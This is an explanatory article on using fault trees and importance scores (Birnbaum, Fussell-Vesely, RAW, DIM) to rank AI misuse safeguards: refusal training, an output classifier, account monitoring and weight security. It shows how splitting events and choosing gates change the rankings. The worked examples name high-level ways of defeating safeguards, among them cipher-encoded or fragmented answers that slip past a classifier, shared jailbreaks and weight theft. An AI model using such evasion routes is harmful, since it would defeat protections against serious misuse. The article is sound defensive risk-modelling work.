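# How fault tree structure and event granularity change which AI safeguards look most important

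## Fault trees and the scores that rank safeguards

Fault tree analysis is a way to work out how an unwanted outcome could happen and how likely it is. Analysts put the outcome, called the top event, at the head of a diagram and work downward, asking at each step what would have to go wrong to cause the item above. The branches end in basic events, which are failures that the analysts do not break down further. Analysts give each basic event a probability and combine these, branch by branch, to calculate the probability of the top event. They also use the probabilities to calculate importance scores, which rank the basic events by how much they matter to the outcome. Engineers use the scores to decide what to improve, test or watch most closely.

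Andrews and Lunt, in *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*, trace fault trees to Watson at Bell Telephone Labs, who in the early 1960s drew a logic diagram of the causes of failure in the Minuteman missile's launch control system. Fault trees were first used on a large scale in the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission report that estimated the probability of a catastrophic reactor failure. Aerospace and chemical engineers developed the methods further.

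Researchers are now trying to apply these methods to artificial intelligence. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) list fault trees among the established techniques for linking a hazard, such as a dangerous capability in a model, to real harm. They argue that a risk model can reveal the bottlenecks on the way to harm and so show where mitigation should go. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) are more guarded, because classical risk assessment assumes that analysts can identify in advance the ways a system might fail, and language models in open-ended use fit that assumption poorly. They also note that the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls for "state of the art" risk modelling by developers without defining it.

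A ranking of AI safeguards computed from a fault tree depends on the probabilities and on earlier choices about how finely to divide each failure, how to join the failures, and which routes to harm to include. Two analysts who agree about how often every safeguard fails can therefore rank the same safeguards differently. Nobody disputes this, because it follows from the arithmetic, but people disagree about what to do about it.

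### Gates and minimal cut sets

The levels of a fault tree connect through gates. An AND gate passes a failure upward only if all its inputs fail, while an OR gate passes it upward if any one fails. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's training text on the subject, illustrates the AND gate with a power supply that goes dead only if two diesel generators and a battery all fail. Its OR gate example is a closed valve that a hardware fault, a human error or a test could have closed. The inputs to an AND gate jointly cause the output, whereas each input to an OR gate is a more specific version of the output, as "valve closed through human error" is of "valve closed".

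For two inputs X and Y that fail independently of each other, the probabilities combine as follows:

- AND gate: P(X and Y) = P(X) × P(Y)
- OR gate: P(X or Y) = P(X) + P(Y) − P(X) × P(Y)

The subtraction in the OR formula removes the double count of cases in which both fail. When the probabilities are small, analysts often leave it out, which makes the answer slightly too high. Assuming independence can cause a much larger error. If whatever defeats X also tends to defeat Y, the true probability at the AND gate may be far above the product of P(X) and P(Y). If Y fails every time X does, the probability is P(X), and Y adds no protection beyond X.

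To evaluate a tree, analysts reduce it to its minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that causes the top event and no longer does so if any one of them drops out. Vesely and colleagues use a small pumping system to show the reduction. Water reaches a reactor through a valve, V, and either of two pumps, P1 and P2, can supply it. With "+" for OR and "·" for AND, one correct but clumsy tree for "no water reaches the reactor" comes to

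(P1 + P2 + V) · (V + P1·P2)

Multiplying out, and dropping repeats inside each product, gives

P1·V + P1·P2 + P2·V + P1·P2 + V + V·P1·P2

The valve's failure alone stops the water, so every longer term that contains V is redundant. Removing those terms leaves V + P1·P2, so the minimal cut sets are {V} (the valve fails) and {P1, P2} (both pumps fail).

Andrews and Lunt expect different engineers to draw different trees for the same system. If the trees express the same logic in terms of the same basic events, they reduce to the same minimal cut sets, and importance scores computed from those cut sets agree. Redrawing a tree therefore changes the ranking only if it changes the logic or the list of events.

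### An example with four safeguards

Suppose a developer offers an AI model through an online service, and without safeguards the model could give real help to someone planning serious harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) makes the same assumption about a hypothetical assistant and describes how a developer could use tests of the safeguards to estimate the remaining risk. The top event here is that a malicious user obtains and uses dangerous help from the model.

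There are two routes to it. The first is through the online service, where a user has to get past three safeguards. Refusal training (R) teaches the model to decline harmful requests. An output classifier (C), a separate program that checks what the model writes, blocks dangerous answers. Account monitoring (A) looks for suspicious patterns of use and shuts accounts down before the user can benefit. The second route is to steal the model's weights, the very large file of numbers that makes up the model, and run it on other machines. The thief then faces no classifier or monitoring and can train the refusals away. W stands for this theft and use of the weights, which is the failure of weight security.

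```
A malicious user obtains and uses dangerous help   [OR]
|
|-- All safeguards on the online service fail      [AND]
|     |-- R  refusal training fails     0.3
|     |-- C  output classifier fails    0.1
|     |-- A  account monitoring fails   0.2
|
|-- W  weights stolen and used          0.004
```

Each number is the chance of that failure in one determined attempt at misuse. All four are illustrative, and good values for a real system would be hard to get. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as an unsolved question how to characterise the effectiveness of controls when many lack sustained evidence from deployment.

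The minimal cut sets are easy to read off, because the tree is already in its reduced form, R·C·A + W. They are {R, C, A} and {W}. If the failures are independent, the AND gate gives 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.006. The OR gate then gives

0.006 + 0.004 − (0.006 × 0.004) = 0.009976

or just under one in a hundred. Leaving out the subtraction would have given 0.010. In a model of a real plant that shortcut is close to a necessity: Andrews and Lunt work out that a tree with 100,000 minimal cut sets has about five billion pairs of them to correct for, before anyone gets to the triples. With two cut sets the exact figure costs nothing.

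### Three importance scores

In the formulas below, Q is the probability of the top event and q is the probability of the basic event under study. Q(1) is the top-event probability if that basic event is certain to happen, and Q(0) is the top-event probability if it cannot happen.

**Birnbaum importance** = ∂Q/∂q = Q(1) − Q(0)

Birnbaum importance is how fast the top-event probability changes as one basic event's probability changes. For the classifier, Q(1) is 0.06376 and Q(0) is 0.004, so the score is the difference, 0.05976. Contini and Matuzas (2010), in *Components' Importance Measures for Initiating and Enabling Events in Fault Tree Analysis*, equivalently interpret it as the probability that everything else is in a state where this one component decides the outcome. The classifier decides the outcome when refusal training and monitoring have both failed and nobody has stolen the weights,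 which has probability 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.996 = 0.05976.

A developer would use Birnbaum importance to see how much a given cut in one event's failure probability lowers the top-event probability. Cutting the classifier's failure probability by five percentage points, from 0.10 to 0.05, lowers the top-event probability by 0.003, while the same cut for refusal training, from 0.30 to 0.25, lowers it by 0.001. An event's score does not depend on its own probability, which Haugen and Rausand say in *Importance of Basic Events* may be regarded as a weakness. In the example, weight theft has a Birnbaum importance of 0.994, and its score would be the same if theft were a thousand times less likely.

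**Fussell-Vesely importance (FV)** = P(at least one minimal cut set containing the event occurs) / Q

FV is the share of the current risk that involves the event. If the top event has happened, FV is the probability that a minimal cut set containing this event has happened. FV is 0.006 / 0.009976, or 0.60, for refusal training and 0.004 / 0.009976, or 0.40, for weight theft. The shares overlap because each cut set counts in full toward every event in it, so the four scores in the example add up to 2.2 rather than 1.

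**Risk achievement worth (RAW)** = Q(1) / Q

RAW is the factor by which the top-event probability rises if the event is certain to happen, which amounts to switching the safeguard off. Vesely, Davis and colleagues defined it in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (1983) for ranking the features that matter most in reliability assurance and maintenance, and defined a separate score, risk reduction worth, for choosing improvements. Switching the classifier off raises the top-event probability from 0.009976 to 0.06376, so the classifier's RAW is 6.4.

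| Event | Failure probability | Birnbaum | FV | RAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, refusal training fails | 0.3 | 0.020 | 0.60 | 2.4 |
| C, output classifier fails | 0.1 | 0.060 | 0.60 | 6.4 |
| A, account monitoring fails | 0.2 | 0.030 | 0.60 | 3.4 |
| W, weights stolen and used | 0.004 | 0.994 | 0.40 | 100 |

Reactor regulation has commonly relied on FV and RAW, and occasionally on Birnbaum importance as well, according to *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, 2000), a letter to the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The letter cites one set of cut-offs under which a component counts as highly significant if its FV exceeds 0.1, if its RAW exceeds 100, or if its FV exceeds 0.005 and its RAW exceeds 2. All four events in the table have an FV above 0.1, so in a tree this small the cut-offs don't distinguish between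 them, and only their order is informative.

FV ranks the three safeguards of the online service above weight security, because the online route currently accounts for more of the risk. RAW ranks weight security far above the other three, because it is the only barrier on its route and losing it makes the top event certain. The two rankings are compatible, since a developer can use FV to decide where a further improvement would remove the most risk and RAW to decide which protection must not lapse.

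Within the online service, RAW ranks the safeguards by how reliable they are. Turning off the classifier leaves the two weakest barriers, and a user gets past both with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, compared with 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 when refusal training is off and the two strongest remain. The most reliable safeguard under an AND gate always has the highest RAW, so if a developer made refusal training more reliable than the classifier, the two would swap ranks.

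### Why the three safeguards tie

FV, by contrast, gives refusal training, the classifier and monitoring the same score, and better data would not change that. The numerator of FV is the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing the event occurs. R, C and A each belong only to the minimal cut set {R, C, A}, so the numerator for all three is the probability of that set. The denominator is the same for every event in the tree. Suppose new tests showed that refusal training was nearly useless, with a failure probability of 0.9 instead of 0.3. The top-event probability would rise to about 0.022, and the FV of all three safeguards would rise from 0.60 to 0.82.

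The tied scores reflect a real equivalence among the safeguards. A perfect version of any one of them would close the route through the online service and leave only the 0.004 from weight theft. Halving the failure probability of any one of them lowers the top-event probability to 0.007. In general, the same proportional reduction in failure probability has the same effect whichever input to an AND gate it applies to. These improvements may differ enormously in cost, which the tree does not record.

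Events no longer tie when they belong to different cut sets. In a worked example by Andrews and Lunt, the system fails if one component fails together with either of two others. That component has an FV of 0.37, while the other two have FVs of 0.13 and 0.27. When analysts draw the tree, they determine which cut sets each safeguard belongs to, and therefore which safeguards tie.

### The choices behind the table

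In their handbook, Vesely and colleagues describe the fault tree as a qualitative model that analysts can evaluate quantitatively. Analysts draw the tree before they calculate anything, and in the example, drawing it involved decisions about splitting, gates and pathways that could each have been made differently.

Splitting a basic event into finer ones can lower the scores of the individual pieces even though the safeguard fails exactly as often as before. For example, "account monitoring fails" is a single basic event with a probability of 0.2, but the analyst could have split it into two, one for the software missing the suspicious pattern and one for a human reviewer seeing the alert and acting too late. The safeguard itself does not determine where to stop dividing. The handbook calls this stopping point the limit of resolution and advises setting it by the purpose of the analysis and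 the available data.

By placing R, C and A under one AND gate, the analyst assumes that a user has to beat all three safeguards. By multiplying the three probabilities, the analyst also assumes that beating one safeguard makes it no easier to beat the next. The first assumption is false if the developer runs the classifier on only some of its products. The second is false if a user finds a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around a model's safeguards, that defeats the refusals and also disguises the answer so that the classifier lets it through. In either case, the classifier's RAW of 6.4 would not apply to the actual system.

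The scores also depend on which pathways the analyst includes. The example has two, and others are easy to imagine, such as an employee who switches the safeguards off for a friend. The handbook warns that a fault tree does not model all possible causes, and that its faults "cover only the most credible faults as assessed by the analyst". FV and RAW both divide by the top-event probability, so adding or omitting a pathway changes the scores of safeguards unrelated to it.

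## What happens to a safeguard's score when its failure is split into parts

An analyst can split a failure into parts without changing how often it happens. If "the output classifier fails" becomes two separate ways of evading the classifier, and their probabilities still combine to 0.1, the top-event probability stays at 0.009976. Every other event in the tree keeps the same Birnbaum importance, FV and RAW. The calculations below assume that the parts combine to the original figure, but people who estimate them one at a time may arrive at a different one.

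The split changes the classifier's own place in the ranking. Importance scores are assigned to basic events, and Dutuit and Rauzy (2015), in *On the extension of Importance Measures to complex components*, point out that the standard definitions assume a tree in which basic events describe the components' failures. A safeguard whose failure is split into two basic events therefore gets two scores. How these compare with the original score depends on whether the parts are alternative ways to defeat the safeguard, joined by an OR gate, or steps toward defeating it, joined by an AND gate.

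### The chain rule

Let s be the probability that a safeguard fails. The top-event probability is a weighted average of two cases, one in which the safeguard has certainly failed and one in which it cannot fail:

Q = s × Q(1) + (1 − s) × Q(0) = Q(0) + s × [Q(1) − Q(0)]

The term in square brackets is the safeguard's Birnbaum importance. In their University of Oslo lecture notes, *STK3405*, Huseby and Dahl use this decomposition to prove that Q(1) − Q(0) equals the derivative of Q. For the classifier, Q = 0.004 + 0.05976 × s, which is 0.009976 when s is 0.1.

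Now suppose that s itself depends on two parts with probabilities x₁ and x₂. The chain rule of calculus gives

∂Q/∂x₁ = ∂Q/∂s × ∂s/∂x₁

so a part's Birnbaum importance is its importance within the safeguard multiplied by the safeguard's importance in the whole tree. Szajowski and Średnicka (2021), in *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components*, credit the rule to Birnbaum, who stated it for modules, meaning subsystems that an engineer substitutes for a single component. It applies again at each further level, so an analyst who splits a part into smaller parts multiplies by one more factor. The rule requires independent failures, and it requires that the parts reach the top event only through this one safeguard. A trick that evades the classifier and also blinds the account monitoring would break the second condition.

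The factor ∂s/∂x₁ depends on the gate:

- OR split: s = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, so ∂s/∂x₁ = 1 − x₂
- AND split: s = x₁x₂, so ∂s/∂x₁ = x₂

If x₂ is small, the first factor is close to one and the second is close to zero. An OR split therefore barely changes Birnbaum importance, while an AND split can greatly reduce it.

### Splitting a safeguard into alternatives

Suppose the analyst distinguishes two ways to get past the classifier. In C1, the user gets the model to write its answer in a cipher that the classifier cannot read, which works with probability 0.06. In C2, the user collects the answer in fragments that each look harmless, which works with probability 0.0426. Both could work in the same attempt, so the probability that at least one works is 0.06 + 0.0426 − 0.0026 = 0.1, as before.

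The old minimal cut set {R, C, A} becomes two, {R, C1, A} and {R, C2, A}. The first has probability 0.3 × 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.0036, and dividing by 0.009976 gives C1 an FV of 0.36. The same calculation gives C2 an FV of 0.26.

| Event | Failure probability | Birnbaum | FV | RAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, refusal training fails | 0.3 | 0.020 | 0.60 | 2.4 |
| A, account monitoring fails | 0.2 | 0.030 | 0.60 | 3.4 |
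| W, weights stolen and used | 0.004 | 0.994 | 0.40 | 100 |
| C1, answer in cipher | 0.06 | 0.057 | 0.36 | 6.4 |
| C2, answer in fragments | 0.0426 | 0.056 | 0.26 | 6.4 |

Before the split, the classifier's failure tied for first on FV. Afterward, both parts rank below weight theft, although the classifier stops as many attempts as before and the developer's risk is unchanged.

Both new scores are correct. If the developer made the cipher trick impossible, the top-event probability would fall by about a third, roughly as its FV of 0.36 indicates. But comparing 0.36 with refusal training's 0.60 doesn't show that the classifier matters less, because 0.36 covers only part of the classifier and 0.60 covers all of refusal training.

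The effect grows with the number of parts. If the analyst split the classifier into ten equally likely and independent evasions, each would have an FV of about 0.06. That is below the FV cut-off of 0.1 in the Advisory Committee's letter, but each would still count as highly significant under the combined cut-off for FV and RAW. With 127 evasions, the FV of each falls below the 0.005 that the combined cut-off requires, so none qualifies. Few analysts would draw 127 events under one safeguard by hand, but a tree that listed known jailbreak prompts individually could reach that number. Since the handbook advises analysts to set the level of detail partly by the available data, splitting is likely to lower scores most for the safeguards with the most detailed test results.

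RAW behaves differently because the whole safeguard has failed if any one of the alternatives is certain to happen. Q(1) is 0.06376 for C1, C2 and the undivided classifier, so all three have a RAW of 6.4. The classifier now takes two places in the RAW ranking, and account monitoring drops from third to fourth.

Laitonen and Niemelä's *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs* shows the same pattern in a small pumping system. The system fails if its pipe, valve or pump fails, and these have failure probabilities of 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.01. All three have a RAW of 98.9, although the pump is a thousand times more likely to fail than the pipe. Their FVs are 0.001, 0.01 and 0.99. Modeling the whole system as one basic event would give the same RAW and an FV of 1.

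In practice, software may not reproduce the exact tie on RAW. Borgonovo (2006), in *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures*, explains that most standard programs set the event's probability to one in the existing formula without first simplifying the logic. If C1 is certain, the cut set containing C2 is redundant, but these programs leave it in. With the overlaps between cut sets ignored as well, C1 and C2 get RAWs of 6.6 and 6.7, against 6.4 for the undivided classifier. The error is small here, but Borgonovo shows that when the parts lead straight to the top event, the formula gives a "probability" of one plus the probabilities of the remaining parts, which is greater than one.

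### Splitting a safeguard into steps

Weight theft divides more naturally into steps. The thief has to break into the network that holds the weights (probability 0.04) and then copy the file out before anyone notices and stops it (probability 0.1). The product is 0.004, so the top-event probability does not change.

The minimal cut set {W} becomes {breach, undetected removal}, with the same probability. Both steps belong to it, so each has an FV of 0.40. PTC's *Fussell-Vesely Importance*, a page in the manual for a fault tree program, calls such ties "uninformative", but this one, like the tie among R, C and A, reflects a real equivalence.

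RAW falls sharply. If the breach is certain, the thief still has to get the file out unnoticed, and the top-event probability rises only to

0.006 + 0.1 − (0.006 × 0.1) = 0.1054

which is 10.6 times the original. If undetected removal is certain, the thief still has to break in, and the factor is 4.6. Weight theft as a single event had a RAW of 100. The 100 describes a complete collapse of weight security, whereas 10.6 and 4.6 each describe a collapse of one layer with the other still standing. On RAW, undetected removal now ranks below the output classifier.

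The failure of refusal training can be split in the same way. Suppose it fails only if the model does not recognise the request as harmful (0.6) and then does not stop partway through the answer (0.5). The product is again 0.3.

| Event | Failure probability | Birnbaum | FV | RAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, refusal training fails | 0.3 | 0.020 | 0.60 | 2.4 |
| R1, request not recognised | 0.6 | 0.010 | 0.60 | 1.4 |
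| R2, answer not broken off | 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.60 | 1.6 |
| W, weights stolen and used | 0.004 | 0.994 | 0.40 | 100 |
| W1, breach | 0.04 | 0.099 | 0.40 | 10.6 |
| W2, undetected removal | 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.40 | 4.6 |

Ranked by FV, refusal training now fills two of the top four places, and weight theft drops from fourth to fifth. A developer who funded one grant for each of the top four events would spend two on refusal training and none on weight security.

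An approximate formula from Laitonen and Niemelä accounts for both kinds of split:

RAW ≈ 1 + FV × (1/q − 1)

In an AND split, each step keeps the same FV but is more likely than the whole failure, so 1/q and RAW both fall. For the breach, RAW is 1 + 0.40 × (25 − 1) = 10.6. In an OR split, FV and q shrink in roughly the same proportion, so RAW barely changes.

Weight theft's FV rank therefore depends on how the analyst splits the online service's safeguards. It ranks fourth when all four are left whole. If the analyst splits refusal training, the classifier and monitoring into two equal alternatives each, their six parts have FVs between 0.31 and 0.33, and weight theft ranks first with 0.40. Splitting each of the three into two steps instead leaves all six parts with an FV of 0.60, and weight theft ranks seventh. The four safeguards' failure probabilities and the top-event probability are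 the same in all three trees.

Laitonen and Niemelä recommend replacing FV and RAW with Birnbaum importance and the event's own failure probability. They plot Birnbaum importance against failure probability, and lines across the chart join events that contribute equal risk, which is the product of the two. This helps when engineers modify a system, because an event moves sideways if its own reliability changes, up or down if the protection around it changes, and otherwise stays where it is. But the results still depend on how events are split. The AND split of weight theft replaces the point at (0.004, 0.994) with points at (0.04, 0.099) and (0.1, 0.040), further along the same line of equal risk. The OR split moves the classifier left onto lines of lower risk, as an improvement in its reliability would, even though the developer has improved nothing.

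### Scores for groups of events

The obvious question is whether the parts' scores can be put back together. Borgonovo and Apostolakis (2001), in *A new importance measure for risk-informed decision making*, took up the problem of scoring several basic events at once, and Borgonovo sets out their results for the scores already in use:

- FV, OR gate: the group's FV is the sum of the members' FVs.
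- FV, AND gate: the group's FV is equal to each member's FV.
- RAW, OR gate: the group's RAW is equal to each member's RAW.

The FVs of C1 and C2 add up to 0.62, more than the classifier's 0.60, because the sum double-counts attempts in which both evasions would work. If each attempt could use only one evasion, the sum would equal the classifier's FV.

The list has no entry for RAW under an AND gate because no simple rule exists. The analyst has to recalculate the tree with every event in the group certain to happen. For the breach and the undetected removal together, this gives the original RAW of 100, while adding their separate values of 10.6 and 4.6 gives 15.2 and multiplying them gives 49.

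Birnbaum importance has no proper group version, because it is a derivative with respect to one probability, and Borgonovo argues that the derivative with respect to several at once is undefined. One possible substitute is the difference in system failure probability between the case where all members fail and the case where none can. Borgonovo calculates this for a component with three failure modes, any of which causes system failure. For the first two modes together, the difference is 1 − x₃, where x₃ is the probability of the third mode. This is close to one when failures are rare. The Birnbaum importances of the first two modes are also each close to one, so they sum to nearly two. The substitute cannot equal that sum, because a difference between two probabilities cannot exceed one.

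Borgonovo and Smith (2010), in *Total Order Reliability in PSA*, quote an earlier warning that "there is no simple relationship" between scores for single components and scores for groups. They propose a different measure for groups, the fraction of a change in risk that involves any member of the group, counting each interaction between members once. In their example, a system fails if two of its three components fail, and every component becomes 10 per cent more likely to fail. Two of the components account for 38 and 44 per cent of the resulting change in risk when scored separately, and 80 per cent when scored as a group.

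Even a correct group score may differ from the real component's score. Borgonovo points out that setting all of a component's basic events to "failed" leaves the rest of the tree unchanged, whereas actually losing the component can change other probabilities, for instance because the same cause may have disabled something else. The classifier's group RAW of 6.4 applies when refusal training and monitoring work exactly as before after the classifier goes down. The true factor would be lower if a developer noticed the outage and suspended the service, and higher if a user who caused the outage had also tampered with the monitoring.

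### Shares that add up to one

Borgonovo and Apostolakis designed the differential importance measure (DIM) to be additive. It starts from a small change dq in the probability of every basic event. An event's DIM is the share of the resulting change in the top-event probability that comes from that event:

DIMᵢ = (∂Q/∂qᵢ × dqᵢ) / Σₛ (∂Q/∂qₛ × dqₛ)

The denominator sums over all the basic events, so the shares add up to one, and the DIM of any group is the sum of its members' DIMs. An analyst can therefore score a group without recalculating the tree.

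The analyst still has to choose the size of each dq. The uniform form changes every probability by the same amount and gives the same ranking as Birnbaum importance. The proportional form changes every probability by the same percentage, and Borgonovo shows that for the usual kind of risk model it gives the same ranking as FV. The two rankings can differ widely. In Borgonovo's comparison of 20 basic events from a nuclear plant model, which uses failure probabilities made up for the demonstration, the event ranked first under the proportional form ranks seventh under the uniform form.

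When the four safeguards are left whole, the proportional form gives refusal training, the classifier and monitoring 27 per cent each, and weight theft 18 per cent. Although the measure is additive, splitting a safeguard and adding up the shares of its parts does not always give the original share. The classifier comes close, with C1 and C2 together getting 26.8 per cent, compared with 27.3 per cent for the whole.

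It fails for the AND split of refusal training:

| Safeguard | Proportional DIM, all whole | Proportional DIM, R split into two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 27% | 43% (21% for each step) |
| Output classifier | 27% | 21% |
| Account monitoring | 27% | 21% |
| Weight security | 18% | 14% |

Refusal training's share rises by 16 percentage points, and the other safeguards' shares fall by 16 points in total. Splitting one safeguard at least leaves the others' FV, Birnbaum importance and RAW unchanged, but when scores are shares of a total, every other safeguard's score changes too.

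Splitting a failure changes the safeguard's score because it changes the size of the improvement being assumed. If both steps become 1 per cent less likely, their product falls by about 2 per cent, so the split tree gives refusal training twice the improvement that the other safeguards get. The uniform form has the same problem with OR splits. When C1 and C2 each become less likely by a thousandth, the classifier's failure probability falls by nearly two thousandths, and its share rises from 5.4 to 9.8 per cent. The AND split of weight theft changes its share in the uniform form much more, from 90 to 56 per cent, because a change of one thousandth in either step has only a small effect on their product.

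Borgonovo uses the chain rule to prove that a component's DIM is exactly the sum of the DIMs of its basic events. The table does not contradict this, because the proof takes the change in the component to be whatever follows from the changes in its parts. In the split tree, refusal training changes by 2 per cent, and its correct share of the result is 43 per cent. In the whole tree, it changes by 1 per cent, and its correct share is 27 per cent. The sum is valid within either tree but does not carry over from one to the other. An analyst could make the two trees agree by changing each of the two steps by half a per cent, but that requires treating the steps as one safeguard from the start, as a grouped score does.

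*Importance of system components and fault tree events* (Barlow and Proschan, 1975) defines a component's importance as the probability that it fails at the very moment the system does, meaning that its failure was the last one needed. Szajowski and Średnicka prove that a module's importance on this measure is the sum of its components' importances. If a safeguard fails when either of two parts fails, it fails at the same moment as the first part, and if it fails only when both have failed, it fails at the same moment as the second. In both cases exactly one part fails at the same moment as the safeguard, so the parts' scores add up to the safeguard's score whether they are joined by an OR gate or an AND gate.

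The individual parts still score less than the whole, so a ranking of basic events would still place a finely divided safeguard lower. The measure also needs a probability distribution for when each component fails, which the kind of fault tree used here doesn't contain. Huseby and Dahl define the measure for components that are not repaired. That assumption suits a pump better than a classifier, which a developer may retrain as soon as someone finds a way around it.

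Neither form of DIM, and none of the three scores in the original table, comes through both kinds of split unchanged. The figures below come from the example:

| Score | OR split | AND split |
|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum, each part | Nearly unchanged (C: 0.060 to 0.057 and 0.056) | Falls (W: 0.994 to 0.099 and 0.040) |
| FV, each part | Divided among the parts (C: 0.60 to 0.36 and 0.26) | Unchanged, so the safeguard appears twice (R: 0.60 and 0.60) |
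| RAW, each part | Unchanged, so the safeguard appears twice (C: 6.4 and 6.4) | Falls (W: 100 to 10.6 and 4.6) |
| Proportional DIM, sum of the parts | Nearly unchanged (C: 27.3% to 26.8%) | Rises (R: 27% to 43%) |
| Uniform DIM, sum of the parts | Rises (C: 5.4% to 9.8%) | Rises or falls (R: 1.8% to 2.0%; W: 90% to 56%) |

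## How AND and OR gates decide whether a safeguard counts

Splitting a failure into parts doesn't change the top-event probability as long as the parts combine to the original figure, but changing a gate usually does. An analyst who draws a gate is making a factual claim about how safeguards depend on one another.

Written descriptions of a tree can leave that claim unclear. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) illustrates fault trees with a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. It lists four failures: AI generates convincing fakes, AND human oversight fails to detect them, OR micro-targeting delivers the disinformation to persuadable voters, OR recommendation algorithms amplify it. If AND takes precedence over OR, as it does in ordinary logic, micro-targeting alone causes the top event, even if nobody has made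 a fake. If the AND joins the fakes to everything after it, every minimal cut set contains the fakes and their FV is 1. A reader can guess which version is sensible, but fault tree software will calculate whichever one the analyst enters.

### A safeguard that relies on another safeguard

In the original tree, account monitoring fails with probability 0.2 whether or not the classifier has failed. Suppose instead that the monitoring team looks only at accounts that the classifier has flagged. When the classifier misses a dangerous answer it raises no flag, so the team has nothing to act on. Monitoring therefore fails if the classifier misses or if the team's own work goes wrong, and the analyst should replace A with C + A. The online route becomes

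R · C · (C + A) = R·C + R·C·A = R·C

R·C·A is redundant, so A drops out of every minimal cut set, leaving {R, C} and {W}. The top-event probability is 0.03388, 3.4 times the original figure.

| Event | FV, original tree | FV, monitoring needs a flag | RAW, original tree | RAW, monitoring needs a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, refusal training fails | 0.60 | 0.89 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| C, output classifier fails | 0.60 | 0.89 | 6.4 | 8.9 |
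| A, account monitoring fails | 0.60 | 0 | 3.4 | 1 |
| W, weights stolen and used | 0.40 | 0.12 | 100 | 30 |

Monitoring now has an FV and a Birnbaum importance of zero, and its RAW of 1 means that switching it off doesn't change the top-event probability. Its FV would still be zero if the monitoring team caught 99 per cent of the flagged users instead of 80 per cent. Losing the classifier now raises the top-event probability to 0.303, compared with 0.064 in the original tree, because monitoring stops working too.

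Real monitoring may also use other signals, such as payment details or an outside tip, in which case the true probability of failure lies between the two trees' estimates. The analyst needs the probability that monitoring misses the user given that the refusals and the classifier have already failed. Test results on flagged accounts don't measure this, because the classifier succeeded on those accounts.

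The score of zero also assumes that the user makes only one request. Suppose the user can make ten, each with the same independent odds, and the developer closes the account at the first flag. Without monitoring, the probability that at least one dangerous answer gets through is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 0.26. Monitoring lowers this to 0.10, because the classifier catches a dangerous answer in 27 per cent of requests and the user often loses the account before succeeding. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the most capable model that the company has broadly deployed, repeated requests are the main concern in biology. OpenAI worries less about a single response getting past one layer, because it expects an attacker to need tailored help over many steps. A tree for a single request would undervalue account monitoring against such an attacker.

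### One event that defeats two safeguards

A shared-cause event is a single event that defeats two or more safeguards at once. The jailbreak that gets past the refusals and also disguises the answer from the classifier is one example. Call it S and give it a probability of 0.02. It belongs under both safeguards, so the online route becomes

(R + S) · (C + S) · A = R·C·A + S·A

The minimal cut sets are {R, C, A}, {S, A} and {W}, and the top-event probability is 0.01384.

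| Event | Failure probability | FV | RAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, refusal training fails by itself | 0.3 | 0.43 | 2.0 |
| C, output classifier fails by itself | 0.1 | 0.43 | 4.8 |
| A, account monitoring fails | 0.2 | 0.71 | 3.8 |
| S, one jailbreak defeats both R and C | 0.02 | 0.29 | 14.7 |
| W, weights stolen and used | 0.004 | 0.29 | 72 |

Monitoring now leads on FV because both cut sets on the online route contain it, even though it fails twice as often as the classifier. Dung and Mai (2025) similarly argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that safety techniques have disproportionate value if they fail under different conditions from the rest, and that researchers should often prefer them to more reliable techniques that fail together. In their example, ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures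 are independent, but 0.1 if the techniques always fail together.

Monitoring still leads when every safeguard fails exactly as often as it did in the original tree. Adding S raised the total failure probabilities of refusal training and the classifier to 0.314 and 0.118, but ordinary tests of the two safeguards would already have counted the shared jailbreak. Holding the totals at 0.3 and 0.1 means lowering the separate failure probabilities to 0.286 and 0.082. Monitoring then has an FV of 0.68, compared with 0.37 for R and C.

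Monitoring's lead over refusal training also depends on where the analyst counts S, the shared jailbreak. Refusal training's FV of 0.43 leaves S out. If the analyst groups R with S, the FV rises to 0.71 and refusal training ties with monitoring again. The right figure is 0.43 for an improvement that leaves the shared jailbreak working and 0.71 for one that also stops it.

A rare shared cause can still matter because safeguards also rarely fail together by coincidence. For R and C, the probability of a coincidental joint failure is 0.03, so an S of 0.02 raises the probability that both fail by about two-thirds. If each safeguard failed only once in a hundred attempts, both would fail by coincidence once in ten thousand. A shared cause with a probability of 0.0002 would then be twice as likely as a coincidental joint failure, but would cause only 2 per cent of either safeguard's failures. As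 developers make individual safeguards more reliable, shared causes make up more of the remaining risk.

### How much dependence to assume

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact probability that two safeguards, with failure probabilities p₁ and p₂, both fail on the same input:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

ρ is the correlation between the two failures. When ρ is zero, the formula reduces to the product the AND gate uses. For refusal training and the classifier, it gives 0.03 + 0.137ρ. With their total failure probabilities held at 0.3 and 0.1, the shared jailbreak corresponds to a ρ of only about 0.09, which is enough to break the three-way tie. The highest possible ρ for this pair is 0.51, because the two cannot fail together more often than the classifier fails. Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that correlations are not directly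 comparable between pairs of safeguards with different failure rates.

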